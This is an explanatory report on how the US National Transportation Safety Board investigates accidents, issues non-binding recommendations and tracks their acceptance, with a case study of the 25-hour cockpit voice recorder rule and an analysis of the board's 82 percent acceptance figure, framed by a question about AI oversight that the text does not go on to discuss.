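# How the National Transportation Safety Board influences safety without regulating, and whether AI oversight could work the same way

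## What is the NTSB, and why call it a knowledge-assessing body?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the United States federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It covers every civil aviation accident in the country and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. For each one, it determines a probable cause, a formal finding of why the accident happened that assigns no legal liability. When it sees a way to prevent similar accidents, it issues safety recommendations, which are numbered, public requests for a named agency, company or association to take a specific action. The recipient is free to refuse.

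By 30 September 2025 the board had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, but the NTSB credits them with many safety features of today's aircraft, cars, trains and ships. Whether a similar body could help oversee artificial intelligence (AI) depends on what kind of body the NTSB is. The best description, with some reservations, comes from a small literature on how governments keep old rules up to date.

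### Members, staff and money

The president nominates the five board members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The chair, who runs the agency, needs a separate nomination and confirmation, while the president designates the vice chair without a separate confirmation. *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation* (Vascik, Oye and McCray, 2014), an unpublished draft from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says that no more than three members may belong to the same political party and at least three must have technical experience. The original law required only two such members, with backgrounds in accident reconstruction, safety engineering or transportation safety.

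A member whose term has expired may stay until a successor starts work. Thomas Chapman's term ended at the end of 2023, for example, and he was still serving in April 2026. Even so, the board is short of members. The White House dismissed one member in 2025 and another in March 2026. The vice chairman, Michael Graham, then announced that he would retire on 2 October 2026, which would leave three members unless a new one took a seat first (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*).

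The members approve reports and recommendations and speak for the agency at accident scenes. The staff do most of the investigating. They numbered 416 on 30 September 2025, down from 445 in the previous fiscal year, a drop the NTSB attributes to retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. Its 2026 plan has 133 positions in aviation safety, 50 in railways, pipelines and hazardous materials, 37 in highways and 24 in shipping. Another 49 are in research and engineering, the office that runs the materials laboratory and reads data from flight recorders.

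The NTSB has an annual budget of $145 million, about three-quarters of which goes to staff pay. The president has requested $187 million for 2027, but the extra $42 million is a one-time sum to move the agency's headquarters. Each year the agency takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents and helps with about 450 abroad. It had nearly 1,250 open cases in March 2026, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026).

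### What it must investigate, and what it can demand

In aviation the law leaves the board almost no choice. Under the U.S. Code it must investigate "each accident involving civil aircraft", so a two-seater that runs off a grass strip counts as well as an airliner. For other kinds of transport there are thresholds:

- On railways, it investigates accidents that involve a passenger train, and freight accidents that kill someone or do significant property damage.
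- For pipelines, the triggers are a death, substantial property damage or significant environmental damage.
- At sea, it takes major casualties and any accident between a public and a non-public vessel.
- On roads, it selects its cases in cooperation with the state concerned, under the U.S. Code's *49 USC 1131*.

It can also take up accidents that are catastrophic or that point to a recurring problem, including some commercial space mishaps.

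The NTSB must investigate plane crashes, so nobody in government or industry can decide that one isn't worth an inquiry. Inquiries into car crashes, including those involving automated cars, are optional, so someone has to decide which crashes to investigate.

Once an investigation is open, the U.S. Code allows the board to hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, and subpoena testimony and evidence. A section on inspections and autopsies in the same chapter of the U.S. Code (2011) lets its investigators enter an accident site and examine the wreckage. The board also writes the rules on how operators must notify it of accidents. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, it must report on the facts of each accident and make the report public.

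These powers only allow the NTSB to investigate. It has no authority to regulate equipment, personnel or operations, or to start an enforcement action, so it cannot write an airworthiness rule, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to regulators, the bodies that can make and enforce rules. In aviation, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation.

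The statement that the board does not regulate needs two small qualifications. Its accident-notification rules are binding, though they only serve its investigations. It also hears appeals from people whom the FAA has fined, or whose licences the FAA or the Coast Guard has acted against, but it cannot impose penalties itself.

From 1926, four decades before the NTSB opened, the Secretary of Commerce had to investigate civil air accidents and make their causes public. In 1938 Congress set up an Air Safety Board for this work, but placed it under the authority that also regulated aviation. The NTSB opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, and its remit also covered railways, roads and shipping. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which became law on 3 January 1975, took the NTSB out of the department because Congress wanted an investigator that could criticise the department's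 agencies.

### Planned adaptation

A regulator writing a rule has to guess how large the danger is, how well the remedy will work and what it will cost. Guesses that were reasonable at the time may look poor twenty years later, and few dispute that agencies should go back and check. President Carter ordered periodic reviews of existing rules in 1978, and Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton each issued a similar instruction. Only Bush's 1992 effort, which gave agencies 90 days to review their rules, left a public record of what the agencies did. Murray Weidenbaum, a senior Republican adviser on regulatory reform, later wrote that it was hard to pinpoint specific changes that resulted from it.

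In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programmes that had done better. They used the term "planned adaptation" for arrangements that combine a prior commitment to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation. An agency that amends a rule in a panic after a disaster doesn't qualify, because it hadn't committed to re-evaluating the rule beforehand.

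They started with 32 candidates. Eleven came from a 1996 summary of what nearly 40 agencies had reported under the Bush initiative. Twelve came from asking administrative lawyers, officials and others for suggestions. The remaining nine were government-wide measures, such as the presidential orders themselves.

They then checked which of these had happened and had affected the substance of rules rather than paperwork. More than half did not meet both criteria. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and nobody could show that they had led to any review. The FAA had also planned to ask the public regularly for the "worst three" FAA rules, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that it ever did.

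McCray and colleagues then narrowed the list using the two criteria. A few programmes changed or scrapped rules without gathering new evidence on how those rules had performed. Several others gathered evidence but didn't use it to change rules. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had an active programme for measuring the effects of its past rules and published a series of reports. The staff interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used a report to adjust a rule.

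The five programmes that survived were the national air-quality standards, civil air safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and two sets of nutrition standards from the National Academies, one for people and one for animals.

Air safety made the list because of the NTSB. The FAA certifies an aircraft design on the basis of what engineers know at the time. Most regulatory programmes would stop there, but the NTSB also investigates accidents to find causes of failure that certification missed, and it has teams ready to leave at short notice. It also examines near misses and keeps a database of accidents, which can show patterns that no single crash would reveal. McCray and colleagues take this readiness to investigate to be the "planned" part, because the government paid for the investigators before it knew what they would have to investigate. They add that authorities had implemented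 over 80 percent of the board's recommendations, an often-quoted figure that needs careful reading.

The NTSB clearly meets the second criterion of the definition, because its purpose is to gather new facts. It is harder to show that the case meets the first. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond to the board's recommendations, which is a much weaker duty than re-evaluating a rule from scratch. No law commits the FAA to re-evaluate a given rule that way, on any date or after any crash.

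Air safety fits a later definition even less well. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a London conference held by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), defines the idea by a commitment to "periodic re-evaluation", and accidents do not happen at regular intervals. Yet at the same conference Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the 2010 survey, listed the NTSB among the exemplary cases. Air safety is probably best treated as a loose example, included for how much investigators learn rather than for any commitment to act on the lessons.

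### Learning and changing

McCray and colleagues found that all five programmes separate "learning" from "changing", and they thought the separation was deliberate. One body reassesses the evidence, and a different body or office decides whether and how to rewrite the rule. Of the features the programmes share, this one matters most for understanding the NTSB.

If an engine part cracks in flight, the NTSB's staff work out why, and whether the inspections the FAA requires could have caught the crack. If they couldn't, the board may recommend that the FAA require a better inspection. The board has no further part in the decision, and the FAA decides whether the benefit justifies the cost, which aircraft the rule should cover and how long airlines get to comply. Vascik and colleagues describe the FAA as judging recommendations on political and economic grounds, which is a fair description of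 a regulator's job.

FAA staff take part in some investigations because they know the aircraft and the rules, but the board keeps them out of its deliberations on probable cause. Similarly, the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, join an investigation but not help decide the cause. This separation matters because an agency that wrote an inspection rule has an interest in a finding that the rule was adequate.

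"Knowledge assessment" is the learning half, which means gathering and judging evidence on how well existing rules and practices work, separately from deciding what the rules should be. Vascik and colleagues apply the term to the NTSB. In the act that separated the board from the Department of Transportation, Congress wrote of a need for "continual review, appraisal, and assessment of the operating practices and regulations" of the transport agencies, which supports this use of the term. Under that wording, the board's job is to assess regulators as much as to investigate accidents.

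An assessor can have too little contact with industry and regulators, though, as well as too much. Vascik and colleagues argue that an assessor with too little contact drifts into questions of academic interest and produces findings that nobody can use. If it has too much, the industry or the regulator starts to steer the findings, and people stop believing them. Vascik and colleagues think the NTSB keeps a balance through its board, which mixes technical experts with people who have government experience, and through the party system, which lets the companies, unions and agencies involved in an accident supply experts to the investigation.

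Calling the board a knowledge-assessing body leaves out its work helping victims' families and hearing appeals. A bigger problem for the label is that the board also argues for specific changes. Its members press recommendations on federal agencies, state governments and the public, and it has long published a "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements. A body that only assessed knowledge would present its evidence without recommending what the rules should be. The label still fits if the dividing line is the power to decide, because the board can't decide whether its recommendations are adopted.

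NHTSA's unused reports suggest why that might not be an improvement. They provided competent evidence on existing rules but, as far as anyone could tell, changed nothing. If the NTSB had only established causes, it could easily have been rejected as a candidate too.

### Waiting for accidents, or for a date

The same idea works differently in the national air-quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants, and since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required a scientific review of each limit every five years.

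EPA research staff begin a review by writing a long document on everything known about the pollutant's effects on health. A committee of outside scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks that the document is sound and current. The EPA's policy officials consider whether to propose a new limit only after that check. Learning is separate from changing the rules here too, but less so than with the NTSB and the FAA, because the EPA's own staff write the first draft of the document.

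The EPA's reviews are due every five years, while the NTSB investigates after an accident. A scheduled review is much easier to postpone than an accident investigation. The EPA has repeatedly missed its deadline, and it began some reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed.

On the other hand, a scheduled review can catch harm that doesn't occur as a distinct event. Fine particles shorten lives without causing an accident that anyone could investigate. Successive reviews led the EPA to move from limiting visible smoke to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across, and later particles under 2.5, as studies showed that the smaller ones were more closely associated with illness.

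Scheduled reviews can also loosen a rule, and some of the EPA's did. Accident investigations seem unlikely to do this regularly, because a safety rule that is stricter than necessary doesn't cause accidents and so gives the NTSB no reason to examine it. The board's research studies are a small exception, but investigating mainly failures will mostly show the board where to add protection.

McCray and colleagues argue that both designs encourage research. If people know that a question will be reopened, on a set date or after the next accident, they have a reason to pay for research on it because the evidence can be used then. They have little reason to do so when everybody regards the rule as final. The particle standards are the paper's best example, since Congress funded years of research aimed at the coming reviews. The paper asserts the same effect for air safety but offers less support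 for it.

### Why agencies don't build this for themselves

McCray and colleagues found that planned adaptation is rare, even though it seems sensible. They concluded that it is imposed on agencies from outside. Congress, not the EPA, designed the air-quality reviews. The push to strengthen the monitoring of approved drugs came from outside the Food and Drug Administration. Congress created an independent board to examine the FAA's failures without the FAA asking for one. The evidence they cite covers only these three of the five programmes, and not the two on nutrition.

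They describe their explanations for the reluctance as simple conjectures. Some are easy to sympathise with. Enforcing a rule that may soon be softened is awkward, and an agency that keeps changing its mind looks weak. Officials also told them that budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone reopening old ones.

Outsiders don't demand it either, which is puzzling because companies and campaigners often go to court over new rules. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that campaigners expect to be outspent each time a question reopens. If they are right, neither the industry nor the regulator under examination is likely to create an investigator as independent as the NTSB, so someone with authority over both has to want one.

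This view relies heavily on one paper, which McCray and colleagues call an exploratory survey. They searched for cases by informal inquiry, expected to find more with further research, and looked almost entirely at American federal regulation. They did not compare the five programmes with similar ones that lacked the feature, so the survey can show that planned adaptation exists and is workable, but not how much it improves safety. They claim only that, where governments have tried it, it has been "at least minimally effective" in improving policy. The later descriptions of the NTSB as a model case come largely from the same people. McCray and Oye co-wrote the 2014 draft with a third author, and Oye presented the example in London, so the three sources amount to one group's reading of the board rather than three independent ones.

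## How does an accident become a recommendation, and then a change?

After a major accident, the NTSB decides how large a response it needs, then sends a "go-team" of investigators whose skills match the type of accident. A senior career employee, the investigator-in-charge, runs the inquiry. Board members take turns travelling with the team as its main spokesperson. Much of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, a guide for the press officers of companies that have just had an accident.

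### From the accident site to the vote

The team sets up a command post near the site, usually in a hotel, and holds an organisational meeting. There the NTSB names the parties that will lend it experts, and divides the work among groups. After a plane crash, the groups might cover engines, structure, weather, air traffic control, maintenance records and crew performance. An NTSB investigator chairs each group of experts from the parties. Everyone meets each evening to compare progress, without lawyers, journalists or press officers. Work at the site usually lasts four to ten days, while specialists in Washington read the recorders.

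The spokesperson briefs the press regularly and gives out only facts. The parties agree at the start to leave news of the investigation to the NTSB. An airline may say when the aircraft last had a major inspection, for example, but not that the aircraft had no relevant maintenance problems, because the investigators haven't settled that yet. The NTSB says this protects everyone by stopping the parties from blaming each other in public. It also makes the NTSB the main source of news about its own investigation.

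Gathering evidence takes months. The board sometimes holds an investigative hearing, where witnesses testify under oath, and releases the groups' factual reports on the first day. If there is no hearing, it puts the reports in a public docket, the open file of evidence on the accident. The docket includes a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation but never the audio. Towards the end of the investigation, the parties can propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations, which also go into the docket, but they take no part in the analysis.

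NTSB staff then write a draft report with findings, a probable cause and recommendations. The members discuss it and vote at a public meeting, usually 12 to 18 months after the accident. The NTSB posts a summary online soon after the meeting and publishes the full report several weeks later, with any changes the members made and any statements they added.

The board can issue a recommendation at any point before then. According to Sneider, in *NTSB's mission is to make transportation safer, but recommendations sometimes go unheeded*, after a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the final report was 12 to 18 months away but that the board would issue an urgent recommendation if it found something that needed fixing immediately. Of the 131 recommendations the board issued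 in 2025, 14 were urgent, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

### Who has to answer

The board sends each recommendation by letter to the organisation it thinks best able to act, which may be a regulator, a state, a manufacturer, an airline, a union or a trade association. One problem can lead to several recommendations. Keith Holloway, an NTSB spokesman, told Sneider that the board might send similar recommendations to the railways, their trade association and two federal agencies, which would make four in total.

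The NTSB asks politely for replies to its recommendations. After an engine failure on a Southwest Airlines flight, for example, it wrote, "We would appreciate a response within 90 days". But section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within that time and either adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part, or refuse it. The Secretary must give a timetable for whatever will be adopted and detailed reasons for whatever is refused. The NTSB must then publish both the recommendation and the reply in a free online database.

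The Secretary must also report to Congress every year, but only on recommendations about airline operations. The report lists recommendations the department has agreed to but not finished, with an explanation for any missed deadline, and those it refused in the past year. A separate law requires a yearly report on pipeline recommendations.

Until Congress repealed the requirement in May 2024, the Secretary also had to send it an annual report on the regulatory status of recommendations. The older text, in FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, gave the board 90 days to send comments on that report to the committees that oversee transport. Section 1135 no longer requires the Secretary to report to Congress each year on refusals that concern cars, trains or ships, so anyone who wants to find those has to search the database.

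Section 1135 places no duty on anyone outside the Department of Transportation, but the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and to report progress at least once a year. Congress can require a recommended change by law. Holloway said it has also occasionally barred federal agencies from doing what the board had recommended, though never on railways.

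### How the board grades the answers

The NTSB gives each recommendation a status label and changes it as replies come in. Staff assess each reply, but the assessment counts only once the board members approve it. These are the main labels in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*:

| Label | When the board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open: await response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open: response received | A reply has arrived, but the members have not yet approved the staff's assessment |
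| Open: acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked |
| Open: acceptable alternate response | The recipient plans something else that would achieve the same aim |
| Open: unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the board wants it to think again |
| Closed: exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board asked |
| Closed: acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked |
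| Closed: acceptable alternate action | The recipient achieved the aim in another way |
| Closed: unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees and the board sees no point in arguing further, or time has run out |
| Closed: no response received | The recipient never replied (the board counts this as unacceptable) |
| Closed: reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that the idea was wrong, was already complying, or was the wrong body to ask |
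| Closed: no longer applicable | Events overtook the recommendation, for instance because the company went out of business |
| Closed: superseded | A newer recommendation covers the same ground |

So the board alone decides whether a response to one of its recommendations was good enough. A recipient can argue with the board, and the "reconsidered" status exists partly for recipients who win the argument.

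The board has the most room for judgement when it closes a recommendation as "acceptable alternate action". In 1999 it asked the FAA to have airliners refitted with better cockpit voice recorders, including an emergency power supply that would run for ten minutes after an electrical failure. The FAA required the emergency supply on new airliners but refused to require it on existing ones. The NTSB still closed the recommendation as acceptable alternate action in 2008, because it recognised that insisting on a refit might have blocked the whole rule. The compromise was probably sensible, but somebody who saw only the label wouldn't know that the board had settled for less than it wanted.

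The NTSB says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. According to Holloway, its policy is that recipients should carry out a recommendation within three to five years. After that, the board should close it as unacceptable unless it sees progress or thinks the issue is important enough to keep open. Some recommendations stay open far longer. In November 2001, a pilot's rapid rudder movements tore the tail off an American Airlines jet, which crashed in New York, killing 265 people. The board asked for a new design standard in 2004, and the FAA published one in November 2022, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*.

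Small changes can also be slow. Nine people died in a 2008 helicopter crash in California, where stiff gloves had made it hard for firefighters to undo their seat belts. The board asked the Forest Service to change its glove policy and closed the recommendation in February 2024 with the status "exceeds recommended action".

Holloway told Sneider that railways and other organisations frequently don't tell the NTSB when they have done what it asked, so some recommendations stay open after the work is finished, which makes the delay look longer than it was.

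### From two hours of sound to 25

On 7 July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus A320 was approaching San Francisco. Controllers had cleared it to land on a runway, but the crew lined up with the parallel taxiway, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The Airbus descended to about 100 feet and flew over aircraft on the taxiway before climbing away.

The NTSB wanted to know what the pilots had been saying. Cockpit voice recorders then had to keep only the last two hours of sound, and by the time Air Canada's managers understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the approach.

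This problem mostly affects near misses. A bad crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the final two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft lands normally and the recorder keeps running, perhaps through several more flights, recording over the earlier audio. Investigators therefore lose evidence from events they could learn from before anyone dies.

The NTSB had dealt with earlier versions of the problem. In 1996 it asked the FAA to raise the minimum recording time on new aircraft from 30 minutes to two hours, and it closed that recommendation as acceptable in 2008. In 2002 it asked for procedures that would make crews switch off the recorder after a reportable incident. The FAA sent airlines a notice to that effect, and the board closed the recommendation as acceptable alternate action in 2003. Investigators still lost recordings, and the NTSB's *Extended Duration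 Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) counts 14 such cases since 2003. It also lists flights that continued for more than two hours after something had gone wrong.

The board adopted that report on 2 October 2018, with two recommendations to the FAA. It asked for 25-hour recorders on all newly built aeroplanes that must carry a voice recorder (A-18-30) and, by 1 January 2024, on existing aeroplanes that must carry both a voice recorder and a flight data recorder (A-18-31).

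These requests had precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets world standards, and the European Union had already adopted a 25-hour minimum for large commercial aircraft built from 2021. The board did not claim that longer recordings would solve everything, and some of its cases had come to light so late that even 25 hours would not have been enough.

In September 2022, almost four years later, the FAA dropped the effort. Its acting administrator, Billy Nolen, wrote to the NTSB that an advisory committee had rejected a new rule "due to competing priorities and resources". Bloomberg News' *Vanishing Cockpit Recordings Are Impeding Probes of Near-Crashes* (2023) also describes objections to the rule itself. The largest pilots' union feared that airlines or others would leak recordings. The head of JetBlue thought other flight data made longer recordings largely unnecessary.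 The FAA also normally has to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, which is difficult when fatal airline crashes are so rare.

A run of near-collisions followed on American runways in early 2023. The FAA held a safety summit on 15 March, and Homendy said in her speech there that the crews' recordings were missing in all six of that year's cases. She said of the 2018 recommendations that "both remain open. That means no action" (NTSB, *Federal Aviation Administration Safety Summit*, 2023). Within days the FAA announced that it would write the rule. AIN's *FAA To Require 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2023) concluded that the regulator appeared to have given in to pressure from the board.

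That may give the speech too much credit. Bloomberg News had reported three weeks earlier that the FAA planned to try again that year, and the press was already covering the near-collisions. The board probably sped up a decision that was becoming hard to avoid.

The FAA's proposal, published on 4 December 2023, covered only new aircraft. A month later a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and that flight's recording was lost too. The NTSB (2024) objected to the proposal in a letter of 31 January. By then, missing recordings had hampered at least 14 investigations since the 2018 recommendations, including seven into runway incidents in 2023, and the board still rated both recommendations "open: unacceptable response".

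In the letter, the NTSB also disputed the FAA's reason for rejecting a refit as too expensive. The FAA had assumed that the refit would affect 29,561 aircraft. The NTSB estimated about 13,500, because it had asked for the refit only on aeroplanes that must carry both recorders. It also thought that many airlines could swap the units during routine maintenance.

Congress settled the question for airliners with an act of 16 May 2024, which required 25-hour recorders on those built after 16 May 2025 and gave airlines six years to refit the ones they already had. The requirements cover aircraft that airlines fly under the FAA's main airline rules, plus other airliner types with 30 or more seats.

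The FAA issued its own final rule on 2 February 2026. Congress had left it no choice about new airliners, but the rule also covers smaller new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, with deadlines in 2027 and 2029. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimated that a 25-hour recorder would add at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. The agency did not require existing aircraft to be refitted, partly because Congress had already ordered that for airliners. It also wanted to study the cost further, since new recorders for an estimated 23,273 aircraft would cost about $582 million before installation.

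The NTSB now counts A-18-30 as a success. It had already replaced A-18-31 with A-24-9, in which it still asks the FAA to require the refit. The NTSB overlooks the airlines' legal deadline of May 2030 when it writes that most aircraft in service will keep two-hour recorders "unless voluntarily upgraded". The remaining gap is mainly among smaller aircraft, such as business jets.

The FAA's rule came more than seven years after the recommendation, even though the equipment was already on sale and Europe had adopted its own rule first. The last airliners may not get their new recorders until almost 13 years after the San Francisco incident.

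### Other ways of applying pressure

When a recommendation stalls, the board can repeat it. In 2016 it asked the FAA to require charter and commuter operators to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. It then restated the request in its reports on seven fatal accidents, in which 39 people died, before the FAA agreed.

The NTSB can also go to Congress. In its February 2023 testimony, *On FAA Reauthorization*, the agency told lawmakers that more than 300 of its aviation recommendations were open and named better access to recorder data as a priority. Fifteen months later, Congress passed the act that settled the voice-recorder question. Homendy was also making the same case in the press, and told Bloomberg that following Europe so late was "embarrassing".

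Often the board doesn't need the regulator. After studying 78 crashes of crop-spraying and other agricultural aircraft, it sent recommendations to the pilots' trade association, which rewrote its safety guidelines and added online training that went beyond the request. When a seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killed ten people in September 2022, the board sent recommendations directly to the aircraft's manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company revised its maintenance manual and warned operators about an unapproved part, and the board closed all three recommendations in April 2026. A manufacturer can change a manual without the proposal, public comments and cost analysis that a federal rule needs.

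The NTSB can repeat a recommendation for decades before anyone is required to act on it. In 1970, it first called for automatic train control, a system that can stop a train when the driver fails to. It made the technology a public priority in 1990 and held a symposium on it in 2005. Congress required it only after a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, in 2008. The railways finished installing it at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline.

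For most of that time, the board's best-known tool was the Most Wanted List, which it began in 1990. The list gave journalists and campaigners something short to quote, and it drew formal replies. In 2016, for example, the Department of Transportation responded to each issue on the list.

The NTSB (2023) announced on 14 December that it would drop the list at the end of the year. Homendy said it had worked well, "especially in the days before social media", but the agency could respond to new problems more quickly without a formal list. The agency credited the list with progress on train control, aircraft fuel tanks, child car seats and seat-belt laws. It is hard to know how much of this progress would have happened without the list, and train control came only after a disaster and an act of Congress.

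Runway near-collisions are a less flattering example. The NTSB (2023) told the Senate in November that they were on the first list in 1990 and stayed there in some form until 2013. Ten years later, the FAA held its safety summit because of them.

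## How often are recommendations accepted, and has transport become safer as a result?

The NTSB counts about 82 percent of its recommendations as accepted, a figure that has barely changed in decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates of 80.5 percent for 1988 and 82.2 percent for 2008, with none above 82.5 percent in between. The agency's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, dated January 2026, also gives 82 percent, for 15,682 recommendations.

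Writers disagree about what the figure means. AIN's short news item *NTSB* treated it as the share that recipients had implemented, while AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* called it a success rate. The board's latest report describes it as the share "closed in an 'acceptable' status". Pimentel's *FAA Responds to NTSB’s “Most Wanted” Safety Recommendations* quotes an FAA fact sheet saying that the two agencies "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time". These are different claims, since an airline that promises to rewrite a manual has agreed to a course of action but hasn't implemented anything yet.

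### What the board counts

The board's tallies for federal recipients in the later 2000s show how many recommendations had each status, next to an acceptance rate for each agency. One formula reproduces every rate:

Acceptance rate = acceptable ÷ (acceptable + unacceptable), with open and closed recommendations both included.

"Acceptable" covers every recommendation closed with a satisfactory result, including acceptable alternatives. It also covers open recommendations whose recipients have a plan the board likes but haven't finished carrying it out. Because planned action counts the same as completed action, the FAA's wording is the closest of the four. "Unacceptable" covers refusals and excessive delays, whether the recommendation is open or closed.

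The calculation excludes all other recommendations, including those still awaiting a reply, those whose reply the board's members have not yet judged, and those the board closed as reconsidered, superseded or no longer applicable.

The FAA, for example, had acceptably carried out 3,090 recommendations and had acceptable plans for another 264. The board rated the FAA's response to 753 others as unacceptable. The FAA's acceptance rate was therefore 3,354 out of 4,107, or 81.7 percent.

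| Recipient, later 2000s | Finished acceptably | Acceptable plan, still open | Unacceptable, open or closed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 12 | 23 | 3 | 92.1% |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 209 | 45 | 31 | 89.1% |
| Federal Highway Administration | 356 | 16 | 46 | 89.0% |
| Federal Transit Administration | 54 | 8 | 12 | 83.8% |
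| Federal Aviation Administration | 3,090 | 264 | 753 | 81.7% |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 314 | 27 | 110 | 75.6% |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 25 | 24 | 18 | 73.1% |
| Coast Guard | 793 | 22 | 308 | 72.6% |
| All Department of Transportation recipients (without the Coast Guard) | 4,481 | 419 | 1,096 | 81.7% |

Most of these agencies oversee one kind of transport, so the table also roughly shows how acceptance differs between modes. The two main road agencies accepted about 89 percent of recommendations, but the agency for trucks and buses accepted a much smaller share. The railway and shipping agencies accepted between 70 and 80 percent. The FAA's rate matches the department's average largely because the FAA received two-thirds of the department's recommendations.

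The pipeline agency's 92 percent acceptance rate is less impressive than it seems. The agency was only a few years old, and it had promised but not yet carried out 23 of the 35 recommendations it had "accepted".

The table leaves out companies, states, unions and trade associations, which carry out many of the recommendations. The NTSB reports that it closed 79 recommendations as acceptable in fiscal 2025. Of these, 44 had gone to federal agencies, 11 to associations, 10 to private companies, 10 to state and local governments and 4 to foreign governments. These figures cover only successes, so they don't give an acceptance rate for each group.

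The acceptance rate depends heavily on which recommendations are counted. By the later 2000s, the board had sent 6,640 recommendations to Department of Transportation recipients, who had completed 4,481 of them acceptably. That is 67 percent of all those sent and 75 percent of those closed. The rate reaches 82 percent only if the count is limited to recommendations graded acceptable or unacceptable.

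There are decent reasons for that limit. An agency that received a recommendation last month shouldn't yet be counted as refusing it, and a bankrupt airline can't comply. But someone who reads that 82 percent "have been implemented" will probably take that as a share of all the recommendations the board has ever made.

The 82 percent in the board's latest annual report is almost certainly still a share of the graded recommendations. The report's wording, which makes it a share of all 15,682, can't be literally right either. It would mean the board had closed about 12,860 as acceptable. With 1,143 still open, that leaves about 1,680 for all the refusals, superseded requests and recipients that went out of business since 1967. The department's agencies and the Coast Guard already had 1,909 such closures between them by the later 2000s, before counting any state or company. A few may appear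 twice because they went to two agencies, but the 1,680 would also have to include nearly two decades of further refusals.

Superseded recommendations are the most awkward exclusion. In July 2019, the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its Most Wanted List. Recipients had done what it asked in four cases, done more in one and found an acceptable alternative in another. The board closed one more as unacceptable and replaced the last with a newer recommendation that was still open. The board's formula excludes the replaced recommendation, which had gone without a satisfactory result since 2004, so the result was six successes out of seven, or 86 percent.

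The board can keep a replacement from hiding a refusal by grading the original recommendation first. According to the NTSB, a recommendation can be closed as "unacceptable action/superseded", which keeps the failure on the record. Any hidden refusals would be among the plain "superseded" cases, of which the department's agencies had only 106.

Anyone who recalculates the rate from the public database also has to decide what to count. The NTSB counts each recommendation it issues once, however many recipients it has, but counts closures separately for each recipient. The database also gives a recommendation with several recipients one overall status, which is the most common status among the recipients still open. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* gives an example in which only two of five open recipients have an acceptable plan, but the overall status is "open: acceptable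 response" because no other status applies to more than one of them.

### Why the figure hardly moves

The rate covers every recommendation graded since 1967, so it changes slowly. Suppose the board has graded 12,000 recommendations and counts 82 percent as accepted. If recipients accepted only half of the next 300, the rate would fall to 81.2 percent. For it to fall to 80 percent, they would have to accept only half of the next 800. In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, and at that pace 800 would take more than ten years.

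Old decisions weigh heavily in today's 82 percent figure because the board used to issue far more recommendations. It issued 441 in 1972 (NTSB, 2008), compared with 131 in 2025. In 1975, its first year outside the Department of Transportation, it closed 637 recommendations, almost three times as many as it issued (NTSB, 2008), and the grades it gave them still count. By January 2009 the board had issued 12,916 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Issued by Mode* (2009), so a few bad years were unlikely to change the overall percentage much.

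Small year-to-year changes in the acceptance rate deserve more attention than they seem to. The rate fell from 82.4 percent in 2000 to 81.6 percent in 2002. If the board had graded about 10,000 recommendations by then, that fall is equivalent to about 80 of them moving from acceptable to unacceptable.

Acceptance rates for single years vary much more. In 2012 the board closed 121 recommendations as acceptable and 47 as unacceptable, so recipients had accepted 72 percent of those it graded. The rate was 65 percent in aviation and 90 percent on the railways, the reverse of their order in the table. In 2025 the rate across all modes was 88 percent. Each of these annual results changes the headline acceptance rate by less than half a percentage point.

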